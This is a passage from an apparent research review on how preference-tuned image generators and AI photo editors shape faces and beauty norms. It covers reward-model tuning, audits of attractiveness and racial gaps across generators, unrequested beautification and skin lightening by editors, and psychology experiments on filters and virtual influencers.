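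The size of the change is harder to predict. HPSv2.1 had only a slight preference for women, but tuning on it reduced the share of men by 29 percentage points. Tuning might amplify a mild preference for attractive faces in the same way, although this study did not measure attractiveness.

Ethnic variety was low before tuning and stayed low. When the prompt didn't mention ethnicity, two randomly chosen videos from the original generator had a 14 per cent chance of showing people from different ethnic groups. That chance was 13 per cent after tuning on HPSv2.0, 10 per cent after HPSv2.1 and 15 per cent after PickScore.

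Cai and colleagues also examined T2V-Turbo-V1, a published generator whose developers had tuned it using HPSv2.1 and two other models. The share of men rose slightly, from about 88 per cent in the generator it was built on to about 92 per cent. The same reward model can therefore accompany opposite changes, depending on the rest of the training setup.

### When different prompts give the same face

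How a generator is tuned also affects the variety of its images. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tuned FLUX.1-dev, which is much larger and newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then gave it 800 prompts that called for people with different characteristics and measured how similar the faces were, so lower scores mean more varied faces.

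Tuning FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 alone raised its score from 0.280 to 0.348 with DanceGRPO and to 0.391 with Flow-GRPO, two common tuning methods. Both tuned models produced near-identical faces for prompts that described different people. This loss of variety cannot be an effect of a saturated attractiveness scale.

When Chen and colleagues added a CLIP reward for matching the prompt, the scores were 0.252 and 0.276, slightly better than before tuning, but artistic styles remained less varied than in the original generator. So tuning on one preference score is likely to narrow the range of faces, and a developer can largely avoid this by rewarding something else as well.

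### The argument over a universal taste

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that tuning everyone's generator to one general taste narrows what people can express. In their view, the average preference may not suit any actual user. They are mainly concerned with art, where an artist may want a picture to be blurred, gloomy or ugly.

In one experiment, a language model rewrote 300 ordinary image captions to request qualities that raters usually dislike, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. About 64 per cent of the time, DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev tuned partly on HPSv2.1, produced a picture that fitted the new caption no better than its picture for the original caption did. The evidence was weaker for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Tuning it on PickScore made its pictures more conventionally appealing but did not significantly reduce its success rate.

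The reward models had much the same problem. When choosing which of two pictures fitted the unusual caption, HPSv3 was right only 38 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. CLIP was right 91 per cent of the time, so the captions were not too complicated for a model of this kind. This helps explain the test with the unattractive face, since that prompt also asked for something the reward model scores low.

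An appealing default is arguably a sensible product decision, because most users want appealing pictures. Guo and colleagues accept that a generator may follow general taste by default, provided it obeys a user who asks for something else. Of the qualities they tested, they say only a lack of clarity could count as a technical flaw, and even blur can convey motion or emotion. Flux Krea, which its developers tuned to their own particular taste, followed the unusual captions best among the FLUX versions, so Guo and colleagues' objection is to tuning toward a single average taste, not to tuning in general.

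This compromise protects the user's freedom but does little to keep beauty norms from narrowing. Short prompts don't specify a person's looks, so the generator's default determines most of the faces that viewers see. Even if a generator produced an ordinary-looking person whenever a user asked for one, advertisements made with it could still be full of unusually attractive people.

*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* argues that a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have scored Manet's painting *Olympia* below average, and that fitting models to present taste suppresses work that people initially reject but later admire. If the same is true of faces, tuning would slow the acceptance of looks that are currently out of fashion. That is plausible, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test it.

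### Correcting the score

Mannering and colleagues' correction for attractiveness has a simple formula. If S is the original score and A the estimated attractiveness of the face, then

corrected score = S + β₀ × A + β₁

A computer chooses the two β values to make the following quantity as small as possible:

(S − corrected score)² + w × I(A; corrected score)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing A would tell you about the corrected score and is zero if the two are independent. The weight w, set at eight times the variance of the original scores, determines how much independence matters compared with leaving the scores unchanged.

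Suppose β₀ is −2. A face with an estimated attractiveness of 0.9 loses 1.8 points and a face at 0.4 loses 0.8, so the more attractive face stays ahead only if it originally led by more than one point. The constant β₁ shifts all scores equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

The researchers chose the β values for HPSv3 scores using 1,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and tested them on another 9,000. The correlation between score and estimated attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

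However, they did not tune a generator with the corrected scores. Tuning is a harder test because it pushes the generator toward high-scoring pictures. The generator might learn to produce attractive faces that the estimator wrongly marks as unattractive, and the correction would then reward them. The β values might also stop fitting as the generator's output changes.

The formula also subtracts the same amount whether the prompt asks for an attractive face, an unattractive one or neither, although Mannering and colleagues want attractiveness to affect the score only when the user mentions it. It does not directly address race, gender or sexualised content, and the votes used to train the next reward model would still contain the preference.

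Chen and colleagues tested their correction by tuning a generator with it. They had noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered HPSv2.1's score for glossy pictures, so they trained a general adjustment to the prompt's numerical representation that has a similar effect. After tuning with this correction, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.251 for facial similarity, compared with 0.280 before any tuning. Its faces were therefore more varied, but the researchers did not measure attractiveness.

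### From small open models to commercial products

Preference tuning is common among current generators. In August 2026, Mannering and colleagues checked the documentation of the 18 models on Arena's leaderboard for open-weight generators, whose weights anyone can download. Ten had undergone some form of preference tuning, three had not, and the documentation was unclear for the other five.

The experiments on attractiveness, however, used old or small generators. ReNO needs one-step generators, which developers usually make by training a fast model to imitate a slower one, and this training can introduce biases. *DefaultShift* (2026) found that one such method, Turbo, slightly increased gender bias, while two others barely increased it. Comparing the same generator before and after optimisation removes most of this problem, but a reward might still affect a Turbo model differently from a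 full-size one.

The strength of the optimisation is a bigger obstacle. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran 100 rounds of ReNO on each picture with a single reward. A company selling a generator has good reason to stop much earlier, because too much tuning on HPSv2.1 makes pictures smooth and glossy, which people dislike. Companies can also combine several rewards, which restored the variety of faces in FLUX.1-dev. The change from 0.15 to 0.87 is therefore best read as what a reward model can do when it is used alone and optimised heavily.

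Google's commercial generator Nano Banana supports this caution. In Guo and colleagues' test, it followed the requests for unappealing pictures far better than DanceFlux did. That shows it can follow unusual instructions, but it is little evidence about the faces it produces by default.

Some commercial tuning could push generators harder towards attractive faces than these experiments did. Qwen-Image-2.0's developers trained a reward model for portraits on ratings of facial attractiveness, whereas PickScore and HPSv2.1 learned to favour attractive faces only indirectly.

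People rate faces from many commercial generators as more attractive than faces in photographs, but Alvero and colleagues point out that each new release may change the training data, tuning and filters all at once. To isolate the effect of tuning, a developer would have to let people rate faces from one large commercial generator before and after tuning.

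## Audits of the people that deployed generators produce

In an audit, researchers prompt a finished generator and measure the people in the pictures it produces. This can't isolate the effect of tuning, but it works on commercial generators that outsiders can't retrain, and it measures faces like those ordinary users get.

### Twenty-seven generators and a plain prompt

Alvero and colleagues gave the same prompts to 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, including products from OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and xAI. A typical prompt asked for a Korean female lawyer facing the camera with her full face visible, and none of the prompts mentioned looks. The prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic or national labels with two sexes and eight occupations, and every generator made five images for each of the 224 combinations. Further prompts left out the label, the sex or the occupation, which brought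 the total to 51,300 faces.

The researchers compared these faces with 89,435 photographs of real people from six research collections, using three automated measures of attractiveness. The first was trained on the SCUT-FBP5500 ratings, in which observers in China judged Asian and White faces. The second was trained on MEBeauty, a multi-ethnic set of photographs collected for beauty research. The third, a check on the other two, estimates how likely a face is to be labeled "attractive" in CelebA.

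Averaged over the generators, generated faces scored higher for attractiveness than the photographs by 1.23 standard deviations on the SCUT measure, 0.94 on MEBeauty and 0.43 on CelebA. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average generated face scores higher than about 89, 83 and 67 per cent of the photographs, respectively. On both main measures, faces from 24 of the 27 generators scored significantly higher than the photographs.

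The size of the gap depends heavily on which photographs of real people are used, and about 78 per cent of them came from a single collection, FairFace. Against the standardised portraits of the Chicago Face Database, the SCUT gap rises to 1.98. Against the photographs in MEBeauty, it shrinks to 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. On the CelebA measure, the real people in three of the six collections score higher than the generated faces. By these automated measures, generated faces look better than most of the photographs that face researchers use, but this does not quite mean that they look better than real people.

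### How human raters judged the faces

The automated measures correlate only moderately with human ratings, at 0.48 to 0.61. The SCUT measure, which the researchers had chosen as their main one, fell below the minimum of 0.50 they had set in advance. For claims about how attractive people find the faces, they rely on a separate study in which 550 US adults rated 760 generated faces and 614 photographs from 1 to 7, with about 20 ratings per image. Oval crops hid the hair, clothing and background so that these couldn't affect the ratings.

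The photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with at least ten rated images scored higher, by between 0.34 points (Stable Diffusion 3) and 2.06 points (GPT Image 1.5), and every difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Generated faces also scored higher among both men and women, and in each of six broad racial and ethnic groups. Sexual interest doesn't seem to explain this. Men who reported attraction to women rated generated men 0.85 points above photographed men, and women who reported attraction to men rated generated women 1.37 points above photographed women.

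This is the best evidence that deployed generators produce unusually attractive people, though all the raters lived in one country. When asked afterwards, the raters could usually tell generated faces from photographs, so part of the gap in ratings may be a response to how polished the images look.

On the automated measures, 14,917 profile photographs of professional fashion models averaged 0.85 (SCUT) and 0.60 (MEBeauty) standard deviations above the generated faces. Still, 23 per cent of generated faces scored above the median fashion model, rising to 37 per cent for faces from prompts for a female. Only one generator, Playground 2.5, scored above the fashion models' average on both measures.

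The effect of a generated face therefore depends a good deal on what it replaces. Replacing photographs of a firm's own staff with generated people probably makes the faces more attractive, while replacing fashion models in an advert probably doesn't. The comparison is rough, because the fashion models differ from the generated people in age, ethnic mix and style of photography, and no human raters took part.

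### Who gets the attractive faces

Averaged over the three measures, prompts for White people produced the highest-scoring faces, and prompts for Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian people produced the lowest-scoring. White faces outscored Nigerian faces in every generator on both main measures, and all 54 differences remained significant after correction for multiple testing. White faces also outscored Black faces in all 54 comparisons, 46 of which remained significant. White faces ranked highest on SCUT and Korean faces ranked highest on MEBeauty, but the same three groups ranked lowest on all three measures.

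The measures give photographs of White people higher scores than photographs of Black people, which may mean they are biased towards White faces. But the gap is much larger for generated faces, at 0.61 points against 0.23 for photographs on the SCUT scale, and 0.74 against 0.38 on MEBeauty's. Alvero and colleagues also calculated how much higher generated faces scored than photographs for each race, then compared the two differences. If a measure adds 0.2 points to every White face, photographed or generated, the subtraction removes that error. Generated White faces still gained more than generated Black faces, by 0.73, 0.69 and 0.45 standardised units on the three measures. The calculation can't correct for a measure that adds more points for the same polish on a White face than on a Black one.

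After adjustment for apparent age, skin lightness, fullness of the face, blur and 38 other features, such as make-up and hair, 77 per cent of the White–Black gap remained on SCUT and 99 per cent on MEBeauty. None remained on the CelebA measure, but the same model produces that score and most of the features, so the adjustment may have removed the gap it was meant to explain. Scores also varied with the wording of the prompt. Faces generated as "Nigerian" scored below those generated as "Black", "Mexican" below "Hispanic or Latino", and "Indian" below "South Asian", which suggests that the generators tie looks to the labels themselves.

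The racial gap can grow while the overall gap shrinks. Between FLUX.1 dev (2024) and FLUX.2 (2025), the overall gap roughly halved on both main measures, but the White–Black gap grew from 0.50 to 1.09 points on SCUT and from 0.48 to 1.59 on MEBeauty. A developer could therefore report that its generator's faces had become more ordinary on average, even though the racial gap had widened. Midjourney's releases show no such growth, so this is not a general trend.

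### Newer releases, and two answers about them

Automated scores and human ratings disagree about whether the attractiveness gap is closing.

| Generator | Year | Automated gap (average of three measures, in standard deviations) | Human-rated gap (points on the 1–7 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 2023 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 2025 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 2026 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
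| GPT Image 1.5 | 2025 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 2026 | 0.65 | 1.81 |
| PixArt-Sigma | 2024 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 2026 | −0.01 | 0.62 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2025 | −0.52 | 0.37 |

Midjourney's automated gap more than halved over three releases, while its human-rated gap grew. Nearly all of that growth came between v6 and v7, for which people rated only 33 and 20 images, so the size of the increase is uncertain. OpenAI's human-rated gap fell slightly, but the choice of images could explain the drop.

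Alvero and colleagues suggest that measures trained on real photographs may miss whatever makes the newest synthetic faces appealing, but they did not test this. The automated measures also seem to overrate some generators. They put PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion 3 far above the photographs, while people rated them only a little higher. If the measures respond to a generator's style of rendering, a falling score over several releases may only reflect a change of style. The human ratings are the better guide to what people find beautiful, and they show no sign that the gap is closing.

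The choice of measure also affects the comparison between companies and open-weight developers. On the SCUT measure, the nine consumer products have about half the gap of the 18 open-weight generators (0.72 against 1.49). In human ratings, the average gap is larger for the consumer products (1.24 points) than for the 14 open-weight generators that people rated (1.08). However, Google's two generators have small gaps on both kinds of measure, so a commercial product need not have a large one.

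### Is preference tuning the cause?

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is evidence against preference tuning explaining the whole gap. It came out in 2022, before Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward or HPSv2, yet its images score 1.57, 1.05 and 1.12 standard deviations above the photographs on the three measures, a higher average than either OpenAI generator's. Human raters saw only four of its images, so it isn't clear that people would agree with these scores, and the PixArt-Sigma results show that they might not.

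If the gap is real, the training images are the most likely source, since many web pictures captioned "lawyer" or "nurse" may show paid models. Tuning would then add to an existing gap. This is consistent with Mannering and colleagues' experiment, in which estimated attractiveness rose further after they tuned this same generator on HPSv2.1.

StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020, makes only faces, takes no text prompts and had no preference tuning. It was trained on FFHQ, a public collection of photographs. Its faces score 0.45 (SCUT) and 0.39 (MEBeauty) standard deviations above those photographs, compared with 1.25 and 0.87 for the 27 newer generators. A generator's faces can therefore be somewhat more attractive than its training data without prompts or preference tuning, but StyleGAN2's shift was less than half of the present gap. The comparison used only 211 StyleGAN2 faces, and on the CelebA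 measure they outscored the newer generators. Current developers also train on much more than FFHQ, so this comparison can't establish how much each cause contributes to today's gap.

Comparing successive releases doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because too much else changes between them. Even models from the same family differ widely. Human raters scored FLUX.1 dev 1.93 points above the photographs and FLUX.1 schnell, a faster model in the same family, 0.90 points above, but schnell has the larger gap on the automated measures. The most likely explanation is that preference tuning can widen the gap but isn't needed to produce one. Nobody outside the companies can say how much it contributes to a given product.

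### A higher average without less variety

Attractiveness scores vary more across the generated faces than across the photographs, the opposite of what would be expected if generators were narrowing the range of attractiveness. Across all the generated faces, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1.53 times that of the photographs on SCUT and 2.79 times on MEBeauty.

Part of this spread comes from mixing 27 generators with different averages. A rough calculation from the published averages puts that part at about 0.35 of the 1.53 and 0.6 of the 2.79. By that estimate, the output of a typical single generator would still vary slightly more than the photographs on SCUT and about twice as much on MEBeauty. On this measure, the audit is much stronger evidence for a higher average than for a loss of variety.

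But a wide range of scores doesn't necessarily mean a wide range of looks, because faces with different scores can share the same jaw, nose and hair. The prompts also named 14 groups and eight occupations, which forced more variety than someone typing "a doctor" would get. Some of the extra spread comes from the racial ordering, since low scores for Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian faces stretch the distribution downwards. Audits of age, skin and body shape show the loss of variety more clearly.

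### Prompts that ask for beauty

Some of those audits used prompts with words such as "attractive", "hooked nose" or "athlete". These prompts show what the generator associates with those words, whereas a neutral prompt such as "a woman" shows its default. A generator might draw one narrow type for "a beautiful woman" and a broad range for "a woman", in which case only users who asked for beauty would get the narrow type.

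Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, used both kinds. They made 26,400 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, asking for men and women of three races who were attractive, intelligent, trustworthy, sociable or happy, or the opposite, or for whom the prompt gave no such description. They then turned each face into a list of numbers, using CLIP and a face-recognition model, so that similar faces lie close together. For each trait they calculated

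L = average distance to the "unattractive" faces − average distance to the "attractive" faces

Distances of 10 and 8, for instance, give L = 2, so faces with this trait look more like the attractive ones. L was positive for the good traits and negative for the bad ones in every group except sociable Asian men. The generators thus reproduce the halo effect, making a woman prettier when the prompt describes her as trustworthy.

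When the prompt named no trait, faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 mostly lay nearer to "unattractive". In 3.5, by the CLIP distances, women's faces had moved nearer to "attractive" while men's had not. This looks like a growing tendency to beautify women by default, but each generator supplied its own "attractive" and "unattractive" faces, so the change could be in those reference faces. The automated measures in the larger audit show almost no difference between the two generators, with average gaps of 0.94 and 0.98, although those figures combine women and men.

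Doh and colleagues also found that the faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 were younger and less varied in age than those from 2.1, and that "unhappy" women in the newer generator looked older and less groomed as well as sad. If the age classifier is right, this is real narrowing between two releases. However, no human raters checked the faces, and the study itself shows that such software can be unreliable. One gender classifier recognised 68.7 per cent of the "happy" women from Stable Diffusion 2.1 as women, but only 11.3 per cent of the "unhappy" ones.

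In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked whether generators refuse to draw features that people call ugly. They wrote 1,496 prompts about men, women and non-binary people, with flattering, unflattering or neutral descriptions. Two generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, drew each prompt as written and again after a language model had expanded it, producing 5,984 images. Sixty social media users in Britain, aged 20 to 35, then rated 1,200 of the images, with three people judging each one.

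Raters judged 86.5 per cent of the images to show people with the three lightest of six skin types and 74 per cent to show people aged 18 to 34. They placed about 22 per cent in the sexualised half of the scale, even though F-Lite's developers had trained it only on images labelled safe for work.

The evidence for erasure was mixed. Overall, flattering and unflattering descriptions did not differ significantly in how well the pictures matched them. But some individual features seemed hard to produce. For example, prompts for a woman with narrow lips produced women with rather full lips. Raters agreed well on skin tone and age but poorly on whether a face looked filtered or exaggeratedly ugly, so the last two ratings are weak evidence.

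University of Toronto's *New KPE study investigates the ideal body, according to AI* (2025) describes a smaller study of whole bodies, in which researchers asked Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion for men, women and athletes, and coded the appearance of the people in 300 images. University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes* reports that the 120 images from neutral prompts, such as "a full-body portrait photo image of a female", included no woman over 40, no bald man and nobody with a visible physical disability. More than 90 per cent showed neat, shiny hair, unblemished skin and symmetrical features.

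Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish (2026), in *How AI's distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia*, add that all the images of women showed young women, and 87.5 per cent showed thin women. Of the images of men, 93.3 per cent showed young men but only 68.4 per cent showed lean ones. Asking for athletes narrowed the range of bodies further, to 98.4 per cent lean and 93.4 per cent muscular, while non-athletes had more varied body sizes. The age range was already narrow without the word "athlete" in the prompt.

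Neither the Toronto study nor the one by Dinkar and colleagues included photographs for comparison. Stock libraries and Instagram are also full of young, thin people, so the percentages alone are not enough to tell whether generators are any worse. Thibodeau described the supposed feedback loop to University Affairs as a "vortex", but coding 300 pictures tests only what the generators produce.

All these audits also weight every prompt equally, but the faces people see depend on what users type and which results they post.

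### Editors that change a face unasked

People also give generators photographs of themselves and ask for a change. Auditors can compare the result with the user's own face, so they don't have to choose suitable comparison photographs, and they can easily see any improvement the user did not request.

In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, Smith (2026) writes that the tool also altered her face. According to Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026), an AI edit of a workplace photograph of Rhiannon Morgan smoothed away the signs of her rare skin condition. BBC Wales then tested several AI tools and found that they also removed visible differences from other pictures. These news stories show that AI tools can alter people's appearance in this way, but not how often they do.

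In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight editors apply 20 instructions to each of 84 portraits, balanced by race, gender and age, producing 5,040 images. The instructions included showing the person as a chief executive, a cleaner or a wheelchair user, and none mentioned skin colour. Two vision-language models judged that 62 to 71 per cent of each editor's results had lighter skin than the original. The share was 72 to 75 per cent for Indian and Black people, 54 per cent for East Asian people and 44 per cent for White people.

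Human raters also saw skin lightening, but less of it. On a scale where 3 means no change and higher numbers mean lighter skin, the models' ratings of the three editors averaged 3.46 to 3.64 on a sample of 500 images. The human ratings averaged 3.18 to 3.22, about a third as far above 3. The human raters also found significant differences by race.

Starting the editing instruction with a description of the features to preserve, such as the person's skin, eyes and nose, reduced unwanted changes of apparent race in FLUX.2-dev by 1.48 points on a five-point scale for Black people. It made little difference for White people, for whom these changes were already small. Seo and colleagues chose their instructions to provoke failures, so the rates are a poor guide to how often everyday edits fail.

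*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use. The researchers evaluated about a million images from six editing models instructed to change celebrities' hair, hats, glasses or pose. For every 100 instructions, the models made about 25 unrequested changes, such as a new hair colour along with a new hairstyle. These changes were more common in images of men, especially dark-skinned men, and of older people. The researchers deliberately left out make-up, jawlines and noses, so their count is evidence that the models make unrequested changes to people's appearance, but not that they beautify faces.

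A small pilot found evidence of beautification in newer products. In *Localize, Don't Beautify*, Ilyosbekov (2026) asked five commercial editors, including GPT Image 2.6 and Nano Banana 2.1, to preview cosmetic surgery on 15 synthetic portraits. Each request named one area, either the nose or the jaw and neck, and forbade skin smoothing, airbrushing and wrinkle removal. The most common failure was "generic beautification", in which the editors smoothed the skin, brightened the teeth and slightly enlarged the eyes.

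He measured how much the pixel colour changed. The median change was 6.6 units in the area he had asked to have altered and 3.14 in the upper face, which was supposed to stay the same. These numbers don't show whether a change was an improvement or a blemish, and they don't apply equally to all five products. FLUX 3, for example, hardly carried out the jaw-and-neck request. A request for cosmetic surgery may also invite beautification in a way that a request to add a dog does not.

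Ilyosbekov found a simple remedy that needs no access to the model. He pasted only the requested area of the edited picture onto the original, which reduced the median change in the upper face to 0.04. Without this step, written instructions alone kept the upper face almost unchanged in FLUX 3's nose edits. In the other four editors' jaw-and-neck edits, the upper face typically changed 62 to 86 per cent as much as the requested area.

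## Experiments with beauty filters, edited photographs and AI-generated people

The fourth link in the supposed loop is the effect of images on viewers, which audits of generated pictures don't measure. Psychologists test it by showing people altered or idealised images and measuring what changes in the viewers. Most of these experiments used filtered faces, retouched photographs or pictures of thin and muscular bodies, and only a few used AI-generated people.

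These experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Someone who has just looked at a series of beautiful faces may feel worse about her own, judge other people differently (for instance, by rating an ordinary face lower), or change her idea of a normal or ideal face. Only the third is a change of norm. A woman can feel worse about her body just because the pictures reminded her of an ideal she already held.

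### Filtered faces and the halo effect

The largest of these experiments examined judgements of other people. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, applied a popular beauty filter to photographs of 462 people of different ages, genders and ethnicities. Such filters smooth the skin, remove wrinkles and reshape the eyes, nose, chin, cheekbones and lips. Each of 2,748 raters scored ten pictures on seven-point scales. No rater saw the same person both with and without the filter, and the researchers did not tell them that half the pictures were filtered.

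The filter raised the typical attractiveness rating of 96 per cent of the faces and lowered none. The average rose from 3.57 to 5.01, and the share of faces rated 5 or higher rose from about 17 to about 75 per cent. The same people also seemed more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy with the filter, which is the halo effect.

| Trait | Average without filter | Average with filter | Gain per point of attractiveness, without filter | Gain per point of attractiveness, with filter |
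|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 4.3 | 4.7 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Sociability | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Happiness | 3.5 | 4.2 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

(The averages follow from the regression lines that Gulati and colleagues published, since such a line passes through the average of both ratings.)

The last two columns compare faces within each set. Among unfiltered faces, those rated one point higher for attractiveness were rated 0.30 points higher for intelligence. Among filtered faces, the difference was 0.12 points. Gulati and colleagues explain this as saturation, meaning that once a face is attractive enough, further beauty does little to raise its ratings for intelligence or trustworthiness. They suggest that filters could therefore weaken the halo effect for those two traits. They did not test bad traits, although earlier research has linked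 attractiveness with perceived vanity and materialism.

The filter raised middle-aged people's attractiveness ratings by 1.57 points on average and young people's by 1.18. Raters found women more attractive but less intelligent than men, and the filter widened both differences.

The filter raised the ratings of the lowest-rated faces most, so the variance of the ratings also fell, from 0.83 to 0.60. Alvero and colleagues found the opposite for generated faces, whose attractiveness scores varied more than those of photographs. A filter changes existing faces in similar ways, so it is a more obvious way to make faces converge than a generator that can draw anyone.

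Raters could have given these ratings without adopting a new norm, because the filtered faces may have better met the standards they already had. But the halo effect gives people a reason to filter their pictures, since it makes them seem cleverer and friendlier. The filtered look could spread for that reason alone, even if nobody's taste changed. Filtering is already common. *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media* (2026) cites a British survey in which about 90 per cent of young women said they filtered or edited photographs before posting them.

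### Filters on one's own face

Unlike a picture of a model, a filtered selfie shows viewers an idealised version of themselves. Psychologists studying these images often start from self-discrepancy theory, which holds that people suffer when they see a gap between who they are and who they would like to be. A filter makes that gap visible, and the improved face may look attainable because it is recognisably the viewer's own.

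There is little evidence. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* (Soman, Mishra and Chakladar, 2026) reviewed studies published since 2021 on computer-altered images of oneself. A search of two databases found 624 records, including duplicates, but only eight studies met the review's criteria. They linked appearance anxiety to self-discrepancy, to comparing oneself with the altered image, and to viewing one's body as an object for others to look at. None directly measured whether people appreciated their bodies, so researchers have mostly looked for harm.

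In an experiment by Fribourg and colleagues, participants watched themselves through a phone camera while filters changed particular features, such as the size or spacing of their eyes. They often found the altered face less familiar and less attractive than their own. But these filters distorted single features, while a commercial beauty filter changes many at once to flatter the user.

Surveys also find that people who often edit their photographs tend to be less satisfied with their bodies, but this may be because dissatisfied people edit more, not because editing makes them dissatisfied. The Chinese study followed people over time to separate these explanations and found evidence for both. Appearance anxiety predicted later efforts to manage one's appearance, and those efforts predicted later anxiety. This is a kind of feedback loop, but it occurs within one person and doesn't require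 any change in what that person considers beautiful.

### Human and virtual influencers

Hangrui Tian, Jennifer Harriger and colleagues at Pepperdine University made the most direct comparison of real and generated people, in an experiment published in *Body Image* in 2026. *Psychology experiment compares how real and computer-generated influencers affect women across adulthood* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the team recruited 303 US women aged 18 to 74, with an average age of about 37. Some saw Instagram photographs of virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters with social media accounts. Others saw human influencers or, as a neutral comparison, houses and rooms.

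The researchers collected 30 images of virtual influencers with varied skin tones, body shapes and clothes, and paired each with a little-known human influencer of similar colouring, pose and amount of visible skin. Eight students rated how closely each image matched conventional beauty ideals, how human the person looked and how typical the picture was of Instagram. The researchers used these ratings to choose 20 pairs. They did not tell participants that any of the influencers were artificial.

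Real and virtual influencers both left women modestly more dissatisfied with their bodies than pictures of houses did. Neither seemed to change women's satisfaction with their own faces or their interest in cosmetic surgery. Older and younger women responded similarly to both kinds of influencer.

The matching makes it plausible that the women responded to how the influencers looked, whether they were human or virtual. The study found no difference between human and virtual influencers, but it could have missed one. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, and less chance of detecting a smaller one.

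Using houses as the comparison also limits the result. Pictures of ordinary-looking women in the same clothes might have made participants think about their own bodies too. Without a group that saw such pictures, the experiment can't show how much of the dissatisfaction came from the influencers' beauty and how much from simply seeing women's bodies.

Earlier results conflict. Dolan describes a 2023 experiment in which both human and virtual influencers made people more anxious about their appearance, but the human ones had a stronger effect. Each participant saw only one influencer, and the researchers told them when she was computer-generated. Another 2023 study, which included an experiment with more than 400 people, found that virtual influencers reduced followers' well-being at least as much as human ones did.

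Average effects can also hide large differences between viewers. Heerey (2026), in *The impact of appearance-focussed social media and self-objectification on mood*, showed 20 TikTok videos to 323 women and feminine-identifying people and asked how they felt after each one. Videos promoting thinness worsened mood more in people who habitually thought of themselves as objects to be looked at than in other viewers. Body-positive videos also made these people more conscious of how they looked, but viewers' mood tended to improve when the videos had this effect. Self-consciousness and unhappiness don't always rise together, so neither is a good measure of the other.

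These are all measures of how people feel. Lin and Bi (2026), in *Designed to Inspire or to Compare?*, came closer to measuring norms by testing internalisation, or how far someone adopts a social ideal as her own. They showed 174 US women simulated posts by virtual influencers and found that the influencer's body shape and displayed wealth jointly affected internalisation. The surroundings in a generated picture may therefore matter as well as the body. The experiment does not show whether the women still held the ideal a week later, or whether a human influencer would have had less effect.

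Virtual influencers may also follow beauty ideals more than they set them. Katy Bruchmann, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, predicted in the Axios article *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026) that such influencers will imitate very thin celebrities when thinness becomes the ideal. If so, they would amplify an existing fashion, and a link between generated bodies and changing taste would be weak evidence that the generators caused the change. The experiments above did not test her prediction.

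### Contrast and adaptation

Two well-known effects could make viewers judge faces differently after seeing many generated ones, and they have different consequences for the loop.

In classic experiments that Kenrick and Gutierres published in 1980, exposure to highly attractive people lowered later judgements of attractiveness. Alvero and colleagues cite this contrast effect and found something similar in their own experiment, where participants rated job candidates lower after seeing attractive AI-generated faces.

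The other is visual adaptation, which changes what looks normal. In the waterfall illusion, for example, a rock seems to drift upwards after someone stares at falling water. Similarly, after people look at faces with the features squeezed together, an ordinary face looks stretched and a slightly squeezed one looks normal. A common explanation is that the brain stores faces by how they differ from an average, and that each new face shifts this average slightly towards it.

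People seem to find faces more attractive when they resemble faces they have just seen. The review *Face Adaptation Effects* (2013) describes experiments in which squeezed faces looked more attractive to people who had just seen squeezed faces than to people who had seen stretched ones. People also found asymmetrical faces more attractive after seeing other asymmetrical faces, and they liked new masculine or feminine faces more after seeing others of the same type. Familiarity may be one reason. *The Importance of Perceptual Experience in the Esthetic Appreciation of the Body* notes that people prefer an average made from many photographs to any single face, perhaps because the average feels more familiar.

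Contrast and adaptation could both make an unretouched face look worse after a series of polished ones, so researchers can't easily tell them apart without also testing new polished faces. Contrast should leave a new polished face looking no better than before, and perhaps less impressive, while adaptation should make it look more normal and possibly more attractive.

This matters for preference data because voters usually compare two pictures. Suppose again that the more attractive of two faces wins 60 of 100 votes, which gives it a lead of about 0.41 in reward score. If contrast makes both faces seem worse by the same amount, neither the lead nor the votes change. If adaptation instead raises the more attractive face's score by 0.1 and lowers the other's by 0.1, the lead grows to 0.61 and the more attractive face wins about 65 votes. The next reward model would favour such faces more strongly.

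Contrast could still affect the votes if it reduced one face's appeal more than the other's. It could also lower raters' scores for single images, as in the portrait ratings behind Qwen-Image-2.0, but the ranking stays the same if all the scores fall equally. Exposure is therefore more likely to feed back through votes by adaptation, while contrast may do more harm to the real people viewers judge next.

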